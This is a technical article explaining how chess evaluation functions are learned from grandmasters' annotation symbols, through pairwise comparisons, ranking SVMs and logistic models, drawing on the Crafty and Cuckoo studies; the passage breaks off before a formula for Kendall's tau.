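# Learning utility functions from human judgements of game positions

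## What experts' judgements of positions say, and what can be learned from them

Strong chess players often annotate the games they publish. They attach short symbols to moves and positions, and add lines the players could have chosen, to show who stood better and where somebody went wrong. Machine learning researchers have used these annotations to train utility functions, which give each position a number that is higher for positions experts prefer. The annotations contain no such numbers. If an annotator marks one position "White stands slightly better" and another "White has the upper hand", a reader knows that White would prefer the second, but not by how much. Learning from such judgements belongs to preference learning, a branch of machine learning that uses comparisons between alternatives instead of target values.

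In the Crafty study, Gomboc, Buro and Marsland adjusted eleven weights of the chess program Crafty so that it would rank positions as much like human annotators as possible. A weight sets how much one property of a position counts. They used 649,698 graded positions from *Chess Informant*, the book series that made the symbols popular. They first published the work in 2003 and describe it in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*. In the Cuckoo study, Wirth and Fürnkranz turned the annotations of a commercial database into comparisons and fitted the weights of another program, Cuckoo, to them. They began the study in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* and continued it in *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (2014) and *On Learning from Game Annotations* (2015).

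### An annotated game

Wirth and Fürnkranz give an example from a game in which White has just made his 13th move and Black is already in difficulties. The annotator blames Black's last move and marks it "12...Qg6?". (The three dots show that Black made the move, the capital letter names the piece, here the queen, and "g6" is the square it went to.) The annotation covers three replies for Black. If the queen captures on c2, White has the upper hand at the end of the line that the annotator gives. The pawn move 13...a5 is the best of the three, but the annotator still marks it "?!", and White again gets the upper hand if he finds the good rook move 18.Rec1. The knight capture 13...Nxc2 is marked "??" and leads to a clearly lost position for Black.

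The annotator is grading positions here as well as moves. The grades for positions form a ladder of seven. Gomboc and colleagues take the definitions from *Chess Informant*, which has three degrees of advantage for each side:

| Degree of advantage | For White | For Black |
|---|---|---|
| slightly better | ⩲ | ⩱ |
| upper hand | ± | ∓ |
| decisive | +− | −+ |

The seventh symbol, =, marks an even position. An annotator writes a symbol after a move to grade the resulting position. From worst to best for White, the symbols are −+, ∓, ⩱, =, ⩲, ±, +−, and the order is reversed for Black.

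An eighth symbol, ∞ for "unclear", cannot be ranked with the other seven because annotators do not use it consistently. In *Chess Informant*, according to Gomboc and colleagues, it probably means that neither side has a clear advantage. In *Nunn's Chess Openings* a reader may take it as equality, and in another book it may mean only that the annotator could not or would not judge the position. The mark for "compensation for the material", which annotators give to a player who has fewer pieces but better placed ones, has the same problem. Gomboc and colleagues ignored positions with either mark.

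Annotators grade moves on a separate scale, which runs from "??" for a blunder through "?" (bad), "?!" (dubious), "!?" (interesting) and "!" (good) to "!!" (excellent). These symbols compare a move with the alternatives in the same position, so a move's symbol is little guide to where the player stands afterwards. A player who is close to losing may get "!!" for finding the only move that leads to a bearable position. Another may miss a forced checkmate and get "??", yet still be winning comfortably. Good moves tend to lead to better positions, but because of cases like these, Wirth and Fürnkranz order position symbols and move symbols separately and do not rank one kind against the other, such as "!" against "±".

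The lines that follow from 13...a5 and 13...Nxc2 are variations, sequences of moves that an annotator adds to show what the players could have done. Most are short, and most lead to more promising positions than the game did. They can have their own symbols and branch into further variations. They are useful to a learner because they add positions that never arose in the game, with grades from the same annotator.

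Annotators have no time limit and can consult colleagues, books or computers before choosing a grade. Wirth and Fürnkranz infer that the annotations are usually of high quality, which seems fair for work that grandmasters sign. But because annotators can use computers, a grade in a modern database may reflect a program's calculation as well as a human's judgement.

### Why annotators give grades

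Annotators could write numbers, as chess programs do, usually in hundredths of a pawn, so that a score of 100 means an advantage worth one pawn. The difficulty is that a human who wrote "+80" beside a position would have to know what the 80 measured. Wirth and Fürnkranz point out that the symbol ± does not indicate what percentage of games White goes on to win. It does indicate that White should prefer the position to any graded ⩲ or lower.

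People in general are thought to find it hard to put a precise value on a single option but fairly easy to tell which of two is better. Wirth and Fürnkranz connect this claim with Thurstone's law of comparative judgement, which in their summary holds that a person's comparisons correspond to an unknown internal scale of utility. If that is right, a learner can try to recover the scale from the comparisons.

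Making people give numbers, or inventing numbers for them, can produce arbitrary values. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues give the example of football, where a corner is worth more than a throw-in and less than a goal, but nobody can say by how much. They also cite a study of medical treatment whose designers assigned a value of −60 to the patient's death. Doctors want to avoid death above all else, but an infinite penalty breaks the standard algorithms, so somebody has to choose a finite one. Nothing about the patient determines whether it should be −60 or −600, yet the treatment the program recommends may depend on that choice.

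### Ordinal and interval scales

The obvious shortcut is to number the seven symbols from 1 for −+ to 7 for +− and to treat the result as ordinary data. To show what this assumes, Gomboc and colleagues go back to a classification of scales by S. S. Stevens. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are two amounts of the thing measured, and that $f$ assigns each amount its recorded number. The scale is ordinal if the numbers preserve order:

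$$x < y \iff f(x) < f(y).$$

It is an interval scale if the numbers preserve the sizes of differences as well, up to a constant factor. There must be some $c > 0$ such that, for all $x$ and $y$,

$$x - y = c\,[f(x) - f(y)].$$

Survey answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" are ordinal. Time is an interval scale, since an hour in the morning is as long as an hour at night. Values on an ordinal scale can be relabelled in any way that keeps their order, but values on an interval scale can be relabelled only by changing the unit and starting point, $g(x) = ax + b$ with $a > 0$.

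Treating the numbers 1 to 7 as measurements implies that a decisive advantage (+−) is exactly three times as far from equality (=) as a slight one (⩲), because the first is three units away and the second is one. Gomboc and colleagues call that nonsense. Suppose one collection of positions contains a +− and a =, and another contains two ±. Their averages are 5.5 and 6, so the second collection looks better for White. If the seven symbols are instead numbered −20, −3, −1, 0, 1, 3 and 20, in the same order, the averages become 10 and 3, and the first collection looks better, although no annotator has changed a grade. Any method that averages the labels, or measures how far a program's score lies from them, therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

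The true steps also appear to be uneven. Hartmann, in a study of grandmaster games cited by Gomboc and colleagues, put the threshold for a decisive advantage at a pawn and a half. By that estimate, +− covers everything from a pawn and a half up to checkmate on the next move, while ⩲ covers only a narrow band near equality.

Statisticians have disputed Stevens's rules for decades, and social scientists routinely average ordinal data. Chess programs break the rules too, by adding and subtracting terms to compute a score and by cutting calculations short when the difference between two scores passes a threshold. Such cutoffs make sense only if the size of the difference is meaningful. Gomboc and colleagues concede this, but they answer that programmers set the thresholds by trial and error and so have already compensated to some extent. They add that scores between −200 and 200, where most of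 the assessments that matter for a game's outcome lie, behave nearly like an interval scale.

Their better argument is that a method that uses only the order of the seven symbols works whether the scale is ordinal or interval, since every interval scale is also ordinal. A method that needs equal steps between the symbols works only if the scale is interval, and nobody has justified treating it that way. Numbering the symbols may do little harm, particularly near the middle of the scale, but a learner doesn't need to assume equal steps.

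### How order alone can guide a program

What the learner takes from the annotations is a set of comparisons. A comparison, or pairwise preference, is a statement that one position is preferable to another, and the usual notation is $A \succ B$. A utility function $U$ agrees with it if

$$U(A) > U(B).$$

Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that anyone can derive comparisons from an ordered set of symbols, but nobody can recover the grades from the comparisons alone. The conversion loses information, for instance that +− is several grades away from = while ⩲ is only one. The survey leaves open whether experts can convey this extra information reliably.

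A chess program can use such a function to choose moves. It tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, up to some limit, because chess has far too many continuations to follow to the end of the game. At the limit, its evaluation function gives each position a number without searching further ahead. The program then works backwards from these numbers, assuming that each side will pick what is best for itself. This procedure is called minimax.

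Minimax can choose a move without knowing how much better one position is than another. In a small example, White has two moves. After the first, Black can choose between a position graded = and one graded ±, and he will choose =. After the second, Black can choose between ⩱ and +−, and he will choose ⩱. White therefore compares = with ⩱ and plays the first move, which leads to =. Gomboc and colleagues observe that minimax repeatedly compares two positions to determine which is better, and that a program could in principle pass the positions themselves up the tree of moves without using numbers.

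Utgoff and Clouse, whom they quote, had concluded more generally that learning that one state is preferable to another reveals whether a correct evaluation function rises or falls between them, and that any function that orders every pair of states correctly is a perfect evaluation function. There are infinitely many such functions, provided that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). For example, doubling or cubing all the scores of a perfect function gives another that picks the same moves. Finding any one of these functions should be easier than learning a particular set of values.

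The observation depends on minimax, in which both sides choose their moves and chance plays no part. In backgammon, a program has to average over dice rolls, and relabelling the seven symbols showed that comparisons of averages can change with the numbers assigned to an ordered scale. Annotators also don't compare every pair of positions. There are roughly $10^{50}$ legal chess positions, and the symbols sort a tiny sample of them into seven groups without ordering the positions within each group. A single number per position can represent an expert's preferences only if the expert can compare any two positions, which is another reason to treat "unclear" with care.

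A learner has to generalise, and it does this using features, which are measurable properties of a position such as the difference in material. Suppose that, other things being equal, annotators prefer the side that has given up two pawns for a knight, but prefer its opponent if it has given up four. If the utility function is a weighted sum of features, a knight must then weigh more than two pawns and less than four. Further comparisons narrow the range. The learner can therefore estimate numerical weights from judgements that contain no numbers, but only by assuming that a weighted sum is the right form. The scale of the weights remains arbitrary, since multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no comparison.

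### Who looks ahead

An annotator who writes ± has thought about what the players can do next, and after that, as far as he can see. The grade is a forecast. Wirth and colleagues call a utility that a learner derives from such judgements value-based: it scores a state by how well things should go from there on under optimal play. The survey covers preference-based reinforcement learning, in which programs learn how to act over many steps from comparisons in place of numerical rewards, and many methods in that field learn something else. A reward-based utility scores only the immediate worth of taking action $a$ in state $s$. To judge a whole trajectory $\tau$, which is a sequence of states and actions, one has to add the scores up:

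$$U(\tau) = \sum_t U(s_t, a_t).$$

In chess, a reward-based utility would give a program very little information. It could award a point for checkmate and nothing for the forty moves before it, so the program would still have to work out which of those moves brought checkmate nearer. The same difficulty arises when an expert compares long sequences. If she watches two whole games and prefers how Black played in one of them, her preference does not identify which of Black's moves earned it. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. With a value-based utility, the algorithm does not face this problem because the expert has already solved it. Each of her judgements concerns a single position and takes the consequences into account, so the program only has to pick the move that leads to the position with the highest utility. Gomboc and colleagues describe their approach in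 this way, as learning how good positions are and letting the choice of moves follow from that.

Fürnkranz and colleagues had offered a different reading, in which a position symbol grades the whole sequence of moves that led to the position and a move symbol grades what should follow. For chess, it is more useful to read a position symbol as a forecast, because what can still happen depends almost entirely on the current position. Wirth and Fürnkranz name the rules for draws by repetition and after fifty moves as exceptions.

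A value-based utility is convenient, but it holds only for one game with one set of rules. If pawns could no longer promote to queens, a reward for checkmate would need no change because checkmate would still be the aim, but judgements about pawns close to promotion would be wrong. For this reason, Wirth and colleagues find value-based utilities hard to transfer to other domains. Reward-based utilities transfer easily, and they are often simpler to learn because they do not depend on how the world responds to actions. However, they assume that an expert's preference is the sum of separate scores for each step. If she judges by something that the state descriptions leave out, the sum will misrepresent her preference.

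A value-based utility also assumes good play, but players differ in which positions they can play well. A position may deserve ± because a grandmaster would know how to win it, yet be worth much less to a program that would not. Robert Hyatt made his program Crafty penalise positions with many blocked pawns, because its human opponents on internet chess servers handled such positions better than it did. An annotator has no reason to mark a position down for a program's weakness. Gomboc and colleagues themselves warn that weights which match human assessments may not be the best ones for a computer.

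### What each kind of preference asks of the expert

Position symbols lead to what Wirth and colleagues call state preferences, and move symbols lead to action preferences, which compare two actions in the same state. The only other kind in their survey, the trajectory preference, compares two whole sequences of events.

Action preferences demand the most from the expert, because she has to know how two moves will turn out in the long run to say which is better. She could compare their immediate effects instead, but such judgements are hard to use, since each is valid only for its own state and there is no known way to trade them off across states. Action preferences leave little for the algorithm to do. If they identify the best action in every state the expert saw, the algorithm only has to work out how to play in the others.

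According to the survey, state preferences are slightly easier for the expert to give than action preferences because she need not evaluate particular actions. She still has to foresee how the game will go from each state. A state preference can also compare unrelated positions, whereas an action preference compares only two options at one point in one game.

Trajectory preferences shift most of the work from the expert to the algorithm. The expert compares, say, a robot arm that jerks towards its target with another that moves there in a straight line, and picks the one she prefers. This kind of preference is the most widely used because it requires no foresight from her, and Christiano and colleagues used it in their 2017 method for learning from comparisons of behaviour. The algorithm must then work out which steps explain her choice. This is especially hard if the trajectories began in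 different states, because the preferred one may simply have had the better start. According to the survey, no known algorithm could handle this case.

The formal distinction is smaller than it looks, since any action or state preference can be rewritten as a preference between very short trajectories. In practice, it determines who has to be an expert. Wirth and colleagues rank the three kinds of preference by reasoning about what each task involves, and their ranking is persuasive for a layman judging a robot. But a grandmaster has trained to foresee how a position will turn out, and has usually already judged positions for human readers. A program that learns from his state preferences also needs to know which position each move leads to, which it can work out from the rules of chess.

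## Turning annotations into comparisons

An annotated game contains moves and symbols. To derive comparisons from them, a program needs rules for which symbols it may rank against each other and which position each symbol describes. For the Cuckoo study, Wirth and Fürnkranz wrote two short algorithms, one for move symbols (published in 2012) and one for position symbols (published in 2014).

### Reading the symbols

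The algorithms read games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a text format. The *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), by readers of the Internet newsgroup rec.games.chess, describes PGN as easy for people to read and write and for programs to parse. A PGN file can store each annotation symbol as a number. *Standard NAG values*, a list from the chess database program ChessDB, has codes 1 to 9 for judgements of moves and codes from 10 upwards for judgements of positions. For instance, "!" is 1, "??" is 4, ⩲ is 14 and ± is 16.

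A move can have both kinds of symbol. In the game discussed earlier, the annotator gives White's move 18.Rec1 both "!" (code 1) and "±" (code 16).

The codes separate the two kinds of symbol, but their size means nothing. A blunder has a higher number than an excellent move, and "unclear" (13) comes between equality and a slight advantage for White. Three different codes, for drawish, quiet and active equality, are all printed as "=". The program therefore needs a table that lists which symbol ranks above which. The 2012 algorithm uses a fixed list with entries such as "?? is worse than !?". The 2014 paper sets out two orders, one for the seven position symbols and one for the six move symbols. (Its text calls each order by the other's name, but the symbols show which is which.)

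Neither order ranks a move symbol against a position symbol, because the only saving move may earn "!!" and still leave a bad position. If the table ranked "!!" above "±", the program could record that White prefers the bad position to one where he has the upper hand.

### Pairing graded positions

For position symbols, the algorithm of Wirth and Fürnkranz works through the database one game at a time:

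1. Set up the starting position and replay the moves.
2. After each move, check for a position symbol. If there is one, store the position together with the symbol.
3. At the end of the game, go through all pairs of stored positions.
4. If one position's symbol ranks above the other's, record a comparison in its favour. Otherwise record nothing.

The program then empties its store and begins the next game. It identifies each position by a line of text in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), which records everything needed to tell positions apart, including whose turn it is. To reach positions in a variation, it goes back to where the variation leaves the game and plays the variation's moves from there.

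Suppose that an annotator has graded four positions in a game, P1 to P4, and has marked them =, ±, ± and +−. Four positions make six pairs:

| Pair | Symbols | Comparison recorded |
|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 | = and ± | P2 ≻ P1 |
| P1, P3 | = and ± | P3 ≻ P1 |
| P1, P4 | = and +− | P4 ≻ P1 |
| P2, P3 | ± and ± | none (tie) |
| P2, P4 | ± and +− | P4 ≻ P2 |
| P3, P4 | ± and +− | P4 ≻ P3 |

The game yields five comparisons. In general, if a game has $k$ graded positions and $n_g$ of them have grade $g$, the number of comparisons is

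$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} - \sum_g \frac{n_g(n_g-1)}{2}.$$

The first term counts all the pairs, and the sum removes the ties. In the example, this is 6 − 1 = 5.

Every comparison ranks positions by how good they are for White, because the position symbols do. Which side moved last doesn't matter, and neither does the order of the positions in the game. A function consistent with all five comparisons gives P4 the highest number and P1 the lowest, but it may rank P2 and P3 either way.

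P2 and P3 have the same grade, but each grade covers a range of positions, so White may still prefer one to the other. Recording them as equal would add a claim that the annotator never made. Positions marked "unclear" also produce no comparisons, because the symbol has no place in the order. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish indifference, where each of two options is at least as good as the other, from incomparability, where neither is. An "unclear" position is incomparable with the rest.

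The five comparisons come from four judgements by the annotator, so they are not independent evidence. For example, P4 ≻ P1 follows from P4 ≻ P2 and P2 ≻ P1. A large number of comparisons can therefore come from far fewer annotator decisions.

### Why the Cuckoo study pairs positions only within a game

In the Crafty study, Gomboc and colleagues pair every graded position with every other, whichever games they come from. With $m$ positions, this makes $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, or about 211 billion for the study's 649,698 positions. Based on the number of positions with each grade, about 35 billion of these pairs have equal grades, which leaves about 176 billion comparisons.

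Wirth and Fürnkranz give two reasons for not doing the same. First, one annotator may call an advantage decisive where another would call it moderate, so a comparison between their games could reflect the annotators' habits instead of the positions. Second, the learning method in the Cuckoo study treats each comparison as a separate training example, and billions of examples would require too much computation. The Crafty study can use so many pairs because it counts agreements in bulk from a table of human grades and program scores, without listing each pair.

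The case for pairing positions across games comes from how chess programs search. A program that looks only a few moves ahead compares positions that resemble each other. In *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, the conference paper that introduced the Crafty study, Gomboc, Marsland and Buro (2004) point out that at the depths programs now reach, the positions are often completely different in character. They conclude that a test of an evaluation function should compare positions from everywhere.

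This argument counts only slightly against the within-game rule. When a program chooses a move, it compares only positions that can arise from the one on the board, and these may differ as much as two positions twenty moves apart in a single game. But the rule loses information. If an annotator marks every position in a quiet draw "=", the game produces no comparisons. Pairing across games would let the learner compare those positions with winning or losing ones.

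Information is also lost when a feature stays the same throughout a game. If the utility function is a weighted sum, a feature with the same value in two positions adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect which is higher. For example, if both players castle before the first graded position, the game's comparisons contain no information about the value of being able to castle. Comparisons with positions from other games could supply it, but they might mix annotators with different standards.

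### Comparing moves

The rule is stricter for move symbols, which can be compared only if the two moves are alternatives in the same position. Symbols on moves from different positions are relative to different sets of alternatives, even if the positions come from the same game and the same annotator graded both moves.

The 2012 algorithm of Wirth and Fürnkranz replays all the games and, for each symbol on a move, records the position before the move, the move and the symbol. It then groups the records by position and compares the symbols of every two different moves within a group. If a single move in a position has conflicting symbols, which is rare, the algorithm ignores them.

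The printed version of the algorithm makes the move before it stores the position. It would therefore store two alternative moves under different positions and never pair them. The rest of the procedure and the accompanying example require the position from before the move.

The algorithm keeps annotations from one game to the next. Many games pass through the same opening positions, so two annotators may have marked different moves in the same position. The algorithm combines their annotations into a comparison of the two moves. The objection to pairing positions across games applies here too, since a strict annotator might write "?" where a lenient one writes "?!". Wirth and Fürnkranz expected annotators to agree on which of two moves is better even when they use different symbols.

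A utility function for positions cannot use a comparison of moves directly. The program therefore plays each move from the shared position and compares the results. Let $s_1$ be the position after the better move and $s_2$ the position after the worse one. A move symbol takes the view of the player who moved, whereas the utility function takes White's view, so the direction of the comparison depends on whose move it was:

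$$U(s_1) > U(s_2) \quad \text{if White moved},$$

$$U(s_1) < U(s_2) \quad \text{if Black moved}.$$

In the annotated game, Black is choosing his 13th move. The annotator marks 13...a5 as "?!" and 13...Nxc2 as "??". The pawn move is better for Black, so it leads to the worse position for White, and the comparison that the learner needs is

$$U(\text{after } 13...Nxc2) > U(\text{after } 13...a5).$$

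The position symbols are consistent with this. White is winning after the knight capture but only has the upper hand in the line after the pawn move.

Wirth and Fürnkranz do not explicitly describe the reversal for Black. A program that scored positions from the point of view of the player who had just moved would not need it. But if the utility function scores positions for White, omitting the reversal would put every comparison from a Black move in the wrong order, and the learner would treat Black's blunders as good for Black.

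Move symbols can also distinguish between positions that have the same grade, provided the annotator has marked both moves. In this example, Wirth and Fürnkranz list three comparisons from the move symbols: the pawn move is better than the queen capture on c2, the queen capture is better than the knight capture, and the pawn move is better than the knight capture. (This implies a "?" for the queen capture, since no other symbol lies between "?!" and "??".) The position symbols give only the two comparisons with the knight capture, because the lines after the pawn move and the queen capture both end in ±.

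### Which position a judgement belongs to

So far, each symbol has applied to the position directly after the move. This can be misleading in the middle of an exchange. Suppose that a white knight captures a bishop and Black can recapture at once. The annotator writes "=" because the recapture will complete a trade of pieces of about the same value. But before the recapture, White is a bishop ahead. If the program stores this position as equal and pairs it with a ⩲ position in which neither side has extra material, the comparison ranks the position with the extra bishop as worse for White. Enough such comparisons would lead the learner to undervalue the pieces.

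Annotators often add a line of moves that they expect to follow. According to Wirth and Fürnkranz, the judgement then usually applies to the position at the end of the line. The program can play through the line and attach the symbol to that position. For 13...a5 in the example, this is the position after 18.Rec1. The method assumes that the line consists of good moves for both sides. If the line includes a mistake to show how it would be punished, the final position is a poor guide to the value of the first move.

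Another solution is to have the program find a quiet position, in which no capture or exchange is about to change the evaluation. Most chess programs already do this before they evaluate a position, because their evaluation functions are not designed for positions in the middle of a trade. They use a quiescence search, which follows captures until none is obviously attractive. Earlier work on programs that learn chess by playing had recommended the same precaution.

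In 2012, Wirth and Fürnkranz used both solutions. They played through the annotator's line, searched seven moves deep from its end (counting each side's moves separately), and finished with a quiescence search. They used the positions these searches reached in place of the annotated positions.

By 2014, they were comparing three options: using the position directly after the move, following the annotator's line to its end, and adding a quiescence search. Following the line without a quiescence search worked best in every case, and they used this method in all their later experiments. They give no figures for the comparison and do not explain the result. They also do not list the seven-move search among the options, so the comparison does not show how much that search helped or harmed the earlier study.

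One likely explanation is that annotators tend to end a line where the result is clear, often after the exchanges are over. A further search then has little to correct and may do harm. The search uses an evaluation function to choose its moves, and if this function misjudges them, the program can attach the annotator's grade to a position the annotator never considered. It is also somewhat circular to use a program's existing judgement to choose the positions from which it is supposed to learn a new one.

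In the Crafty study, Gomboc and colleagues instead left each symbol on its original position and had the program search ahead from there before giving a score. In their main experiments, the program could examine up to 16,384 positions for each score. Learning had been unsuccessful when they scored the graded position directly or after only a quiescence search. Annotators evidently do grade positions that are far from quiet, because some led to so many sequences of captures that the program could not finish looking even one move ahead within the limit. Gomboc and colleagues left these positions out of the affected calculation.

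The two approaches differ in how much computation they need. In the Cuckoo study, the program chooses its positions once, before learning begins, and their features stay fixed. In the Crafty study, the program has to search again from every position whenever a weight changes. The advantage is that the human grades test the program as it will play in a real game, where it also searches before evaluating.

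Attaching a symbol to the position directly after a move also affects whose turn it is in the labelled positions. Gomboc and colleagues found that annotators are much more likely to record an advantage for the player who has just moved. Of the 154,902 positions marked +− in their collection, Black was to move in 153,182, or 99 per cent. Of the 79,192 marked −+, White was to move in 78,303, also 99 per cent. This is probably because annotators write the symbol after the move that demonstrates the advantage.

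They warn that a learning program could conclude from this pattern that it is bad to be the next to move. The danger is greatest for a utility function with a feature for whose turn it is, which Cuckoo's function lacks. The pairs of moves avoid the problem as long as the program uses the positions directly after them, because it is then the same player's turn in both. If the program follows two lines of different lengths to their ends, the player to move may differ.

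### What the ChessBase database yielded

Wirth and Fürnkranz took their games from ChessBase's Mega Database 2012, which they believed to be the largest collection of professionally annotated games. Most of the annotators were grandmasters. The database contained more than five million games, but fewer than 2% were annotated. ChessBase counted about 66,000 annotated games, while Wirth and Fürnkranz counted 86,767 because they included games with only a few symbols.

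| | Comparisons | Average per annotated game |
|---|---|---|
| From position symbols | 5.05 million | 58 |
| From move symbols | 0.19 million | 2 |

The position symbols produced about 27 times as many comparisons as the move symbols, largely because a graded position can pair with any other graded position in its game, while a marked move can pair only with another marked move from the same position. Annotators often mark a move without marking any of its alternatives.

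The program had to discard most of the move annotations. The annotated games contained 1.67 million annotated moves, or about 19 per game, but Wirth and Fürnkranz counted only 343,634 symbols that occurred in pairs on different moves from the same position. The algorithm derived 271,925 preferences from them, of which 190,143 were unambiguous and ranked one move above the other.

The number of position comparisons averages 58 but varies widely between games, because it grows roughly with the square of the number of graded positions. Four positions make 6 pairs, but forty make 780. A thoroughly annotated game can therefore have over a hundred times as much influence on the learner as a lightly annotated one, though the annotator has made only ten times as many judgements. Pairing across games avoids this, because each position then forms a pair with every other position in the collection,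 so a game with ten times as many positions takes part in roughly ten times as many pairs.

Even a large set of comparisons may contain little information about some features. In the move comparisons of 2012, the castling feature had the same value in both positions in 84.6 per cent of cases. For one bishop feature, the figure was 99.7 per cent, so only about 600 of the roughly 190,000 comparisons could help the learner set that feature's weight.

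## Fitting the utility function

With the comparisons in hand, the learner needs weights that agree with as many of them as possible. Let $\phi(s)$ be the list of feature values for position $s$, and let $w$ be the list of weights. The utility function is then a weighted sum:

$$U(s) = w\cdot\phi(s) = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s).$$

### Comparisons as a classification problem

Because $U$ is a weighted sum, an annotator's preference for A over B becomes a condition on the weights:

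$$U(A) - U(B) = w\cdot\big(\phi(A)-\phi(B)\big) > 0.$$

Wirth and Fürnkranz represent each pair of positions as a list of the differences between their features. This turns the ranking problem into binary classification, the task of sorting examples into two classes. Each comparison supplies a positive example, and reversing the order of the pair flips every sign to give a negative one. The learner looks for a plane through the origin with all the positive examples on one side, and its coefficients are the weights of the utility function.

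Take two features, material and king safety, both measured from White's side. Position B has neither advantage, so $\phi(B) = (0,0)$. In A, White is one unit of material ahead, so $\phi(A) = (1,0)$. In C, his king is one unit safer, so $\phi(C) = (0,1)$. An annotator prefers A to C and C to B. The differences and the conditions they put on the weights are:

| Comparison | Feature difference | Condition |
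|---|---|---|
| A ≻ C | (1, −1) | $w_1 - w_2 > 0$ |
| C ≻ B | (0, 1) | $w_2 > 0$ |

Weights fit the annotator's judgements if the weight on material is larger than the weight on king safety and both are positive, as with (2, 1), (3, 1) and (100, 99). The annotator never compared A with B, but the difference between them, (1, 0), is the sum of the two differences in the table. Any weights that satisfy both conditions therefore also give A a higher utility than B.

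Real annotations contain mistakes and contradictions, so usually no weights satisfy every condition. Most methods therefore minimise a penalty that changes gradually with the difference $d = U(A) - U(B)$, where A is the position preferred to B. Minimising the number of misordered pairs would be more direct, but Wirth and colleagues note that this count is difficult to optimise. A small change to the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the count stays the same and the learner can't use it to decide which way to adjust the weights. The count also treats a pair that is nearly right like one that is badly wrong.

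### Margins and probabilities

The ranking SVM (support vector machine), which the Cuckoo study used, comes from work on search engines. Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, wanted to train a search engine on records of what users clicked, because relevance judgements by experts were expensive. His method requires the preferred item of each pair to be ahead by a margin, which by convention is 1. It allows shortfalls at a price. For comparisons $A_i \succ B_i$, the learner solves

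$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + K\sum_i \xi_i$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\big(\phi(A_i)-\phi(B_i)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\xi_i,\qquad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The number $\xi_i$ is the amount by which pair $i$ falls short of the margin. At the solution it equals $\max(0,\,1-d_i)$, a penalty known as the hinge loss. The term $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Without it the margin would mean little, since weights that order every pair correctly could reach any margin by growing. The constant $K$ sets the price of a shortfall relative to the size of the weights. (Most authors call it $C$, which here would clash with the position.)

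In the example, a margin of 1 requires $w_2 \ge 1$ and $w_1 \ge w_2 + 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both are (2, 1), which give A a utility of 2, C a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0. The ranking SVM finds these weights whenever $K$ is at least 3. With $K = 1$, the solution is (1, 0), because larger weights increase the penalty on the size of the weights by more than they reduce the penalty for margin violations. King safety then has zero weight, and C ties with B even though the annotator preferred C.

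A low $K$ can suppress a feature that matters, while a high one can fit the weights to noise in the data. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, the dissertation that revisits the Cuckoo study, reports trying values of 1, 0.01 and 0.00001 on training sets of four sizes. The best values differed widely and followed no visible pattern. This may be partly because the sum of shortfalls grows with the number of comparisons, so the same $K$ gives that sum more influence with five million pairs than with half a million.

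Wirth found that the penalty on large weights made no difference to the results with sixteen features and the full set of comparisons. This is unsurprising, because sixteen weights can hardly overfit millions of comparisons. He dropped the penalty in his later experiments, which left a linear program: minimizing a sum of shortfalls under linear constraints. A commercial solver handled this much faster, and he used the time saved to compute the weights more exactly.

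The other common approach treats each comparison as a random event. The larger the difference in utility, the more likely the annotator is to prefer the better position:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(A)-U(B))}} = \frac{e^{U(A)}}{e^{U(A)}+e^{U(B)}}.$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and the curve is the logistic function. The learner chooses the weights that make the observed comparisons most probable, which means minimising

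$$-\sum_i \log P(A_i \succ B_i) = \sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-d_i}\big).$$

With the weights (2, 1), A is ahead of C by 1 and C is ahead of B by 1, so the model gives each of these preferences a probability of 0.73. A is ahead of B by 2, so that preference has a probability of 0.88. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the odds multiply when the differences add, so the odds for A over B are about 7.4 to 1.

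Doubling the weights to (4, 2) keeps the order the same but raises the probabilities of the observed comparisons to 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and tripling the weights would raise them further. Therefore, when some set of weights orders every pair correctly, the logistic objective has no best solution, and the learner needs a penalty on large weights here too. Contradictory comparisons also stop the weights from growing, because the objective heavily penalizes very confident predictions that are wrong.

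The penalties for a single pair compare as follows:

| Difference $d$ | Misordered pairs | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 4 | 3.05 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Under the hinge loss, only pairs that are in the wrong order, or where the preferred position is ahead by less than 1, influence the solution, whereas the logistic loss gives every pair some influence, though very little once the preferred position is far ahead.

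The logistic and hinge losses give different results when annotators disagree. Suppose ten annotators compare A with C, seven prefer A, and no other data or penalties affect the two positions. The logistic loss puts A's utility above C's by $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, so the model's probability that A is preferred is exactly 0.7. If nine of the ten prefer A, the gap grows to about 2.2. The hinge loss gives a gap of 1 in both cases, because the size of the majority doesn't affect the result. The logistic model therefore gets more information from repeated comparisons, provided that the rate of disagreement reflects the difference in utility.

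The hinge and logistic losses have no upper limit, so one pair that the annotator got badly wrong can add as much to the total loss as several pairs that are slightly out of order. Other losses tolerate such errors better. The advantage of these two is that they are convex when the utility function is a weighted sum. Any set of weights that no small change can improve is therefore the best possible, and the learner cannot get stuck on a poor solution.

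### Maximising tau directly

The ranking SVM approximately maximises Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement. In UT Dallas' *Lecture 26 Ranking*, its target is the average tau between the predicted and correct rankings. For rankings without ties, maximising tau is the same as minimising the number of misordered pairs. The hinge loss approximates that number from above, since every misordered pair adds at least 1 to the loss.

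In the Crafty study, Gomboc and colleagues did without the substitute. They compared the program's scores with the annotators' grades over all pairs of positions. A pair is concordant if the scores and the grades put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs among $m$ positions, then

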